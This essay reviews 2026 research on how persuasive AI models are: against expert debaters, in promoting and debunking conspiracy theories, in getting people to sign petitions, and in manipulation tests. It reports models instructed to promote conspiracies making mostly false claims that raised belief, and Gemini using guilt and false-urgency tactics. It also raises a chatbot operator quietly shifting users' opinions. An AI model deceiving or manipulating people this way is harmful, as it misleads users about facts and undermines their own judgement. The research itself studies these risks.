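*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

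| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from a survey panel | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

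The newer models were only slightly more persuasive than the best one tested in 2025, which had moved people by 11.8 points, though the people and issues were different. Later models may do better. In a follow-up survey of 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

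### Good evidence or too much to check?

People might move towards the AI's position because they respond sensibly to evidence. Facts persuaded them more than appeals to their values did, and the more facts the AI gave, the more it persuaded them. This is roughly what Sperber and Mercier would predict. A person who changes their mind after nine minutes of mostly accurate information may simply have learned something, which would not be a vulnerability.

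But they might also be persuaded because they can't check so many claims at conversational speed. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Checking each one for two minutes would take more than an hour. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made only about 12 claims and lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters.

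That result fits either explanation, since a slower AI also provides less evidence. A more revealing result is that false claims apparently work as well as true ones. Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied ($r = 0.05$).

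So people do seem to respond to evidence, but in a fast conversation they can't tell how much of it is real. They may be reasoning no worse than a gambler who bets on false odds. The participants became easier to persuade when they had more to evaluate than they could manage, which counts against Mercier's argument that people fall back on rejecting what they hear when their defences are overwhelmed.

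### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. About a quarter no longer leaned towards the theory. When the team later told a model to argue without facts or evidence, the effect disappeared. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues extended the method to theories about events that were still unfolding.

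This looked like good news, because it suggested that facts could persuade people whom many had considered beyond argument. But an AI can also argue for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans who each named a theory they were unsure about. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie.

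In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after the conversation. People also thought the misleading model had better arguments and was more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory.

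Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7 percent that far. After the misleading conversations, a model explained which claims had been false, and average belief fell below where it had started. The participant who had been 99 percent confident ended at 10 percent. But these corrections came immediately, and a real attacker would not supply them.

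Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, reducing its effect to 4.6 points, and hardly changed how well it argued against them. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. It could still mislead people a little by choosing facts that seemed to support the theory and leaving out their context.

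The final experiment used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. Gemini and Grok did this even though more than 80 percent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Newer models can therefore be more dangerous or safer, depending on how their developers train them.

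Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. After a model argued against their theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Models that promoted a theory raised that proportion by at most about 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. People may worry about their reputation when they repeat something doubtful, even if they privately find it convincing.

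### Getting people to act

An attacker usually wants people to do something, and the methods that best change people's opinions are not the best at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

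Instructions that made the models better at changing opinions of the petition did not get it more signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Mixing methods, including appeals to emotion and helping people plan what they would do, raised it by 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. The models were therefore mostly getting supporters to act, which is much easier than getting opponents to sign.

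AI also raised more money than professionals. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. When participants made another donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

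*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied methods closer to what philosophers call manipulation. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on a public policy, or their choice between two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

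In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 percent otherwise. But the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on another group with more. The model had the most influence on investments and the least on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

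These results suggest that the crude tricks in catalogues of manipulation may be less useful than a stream of plausible claims. They don't show that manipulation is harmless, because participants risked only a small bonus and the researchers could not ethically test whether the model could persuade someone to give up their savings.

### Refusing to be argued with

One defence is to stop accepting arguments. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later republished on his blog, Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters. He found Velikovsky completely convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when he read other eccentric historians, who were just as persuasive but contradicted one another.

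Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should trust the professors. If false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is right. He thinks most people sensibly take this attitude to most clever arguments, because otherwise anyone who argued well could talk them into anything. The widow would be safer from the roofer if she refused to discuss her roof with him.

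Someone who defends themselves by ignoring all strange conclusions will also ignore the true ones, and in some communities "astrology doesn't work" is a strange conclusion. Alexander admits that the few people who do follow arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

Participants in the AI experiments mostly did not defend themselves this way, since they changed their answers within minutes. But they had little to lose by doing so. A person who moves 10 points on a survey about housing policy might be much more stubborn if the same chatbot tried to talk them into giving up their own house.

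### Inoculation against misinformation

A less drastic defence is to teach people how others might mislead them. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build resistance to persuasion by first encountering a weak version of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. In *Bad News*, a modern game based on this idea, players run a fake news site and learn techniques such as stirring up emotion and impersonating experts.

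In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported experiments with short videos that explained such techniques. They also ran the videos as adverts on YouTube, where viewers became about 5 percentage points better at recognising a technique. The gain is small, but adverts can reach millions of people cheaply. The improvement may not last, however. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit of the game lasted for three months when they kept testing people, but faded within about two months when they didn't.

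Critics worry that inoculation teaches people to distrust everything. To test this, researchers have to look at how people treat true news as well as false. If $H$ is the share of false headlines that someone calls false, and $F$ is the share of true headlines they wrongly call false, their ability to tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a player rejects 70 percent of false headlines and 30 percent of true ones before the game, then 84 percent and 48 percent afterwards. The player catches more fakes, but $d'$ is about 1.05 both times, so they have only become more suspicious. If 5 of every 100 headlines they see are false, they now catch less than one more fake and reject 17 more true stories.

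In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several experiments on *Bad News* and similar games and found roughly this pattern. But in 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues, including one of the game's creators, pooled 33 inoculation experiments and found that people got better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious overall. The larger analysis deserves more weight, though a replication by a team with no stake in the games would be welcome.

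It is also unclear how much inoculation would help against a persuasive chatbot. Inoculation teaches people to recognise emotional language and scapegoating, but the most persuasive models mainly use facts, or claims that look like facts, and a reader can't tell from a statistic's style whether it is made up.

### Who gets fifteen minutes of your attention?

The six severity questions give quite different answers for campaigns and chatbots.

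| | Campaign contact just before a general election | Chatbots on political issues | Chatbots promoting conspiracy theories | Chatbots asking for a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | About once in 800 contacts, if at all | Reliably on average, by about 9 to 14 points | Reliably on average, by about 12 to 23 points, if the model complies | 13 to 20 more signatures per 100 people |
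| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Yes, but rarely gets it | Yes, in either direction | Yes, unless the model refuses | Yes, mainly among people who already agree |
| How many people does it work on? | Small groups, in some elections | Most kinds of people | People of all political views, especially those who trust AI | Mostly existing supporters |
| Does the target notice? | Yes | They notice the argument but rarely the false claims | Often not, and they rate the model highly | They know what they are signing |
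| How long does it last? | Early effects fade before the vote | About 40 percent after a month, about 15 percent after most of a year | Untested, since the researchers corrected it at once | The signature lasts, but the willingness to sign again is untested |
| How hard is it to repair? | Little to repair | Hard for the listener, easier for the developer | Fairly easy with a prompt correction or a model that refuses | Untested |

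The chatbot figures come from paid participants, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to discuss policy with a machine. If 1 percent of a million voters agreed to a conversation, and the 1.9-point shift that lasted for months turned entirely into votes, the campaign would gain 190 votes. It would probably do better to spend the effort on reaching more people.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. It could also repeat the argument before the effect faded. No published experiment has tested how months of such conversations would affect someone's opinions.
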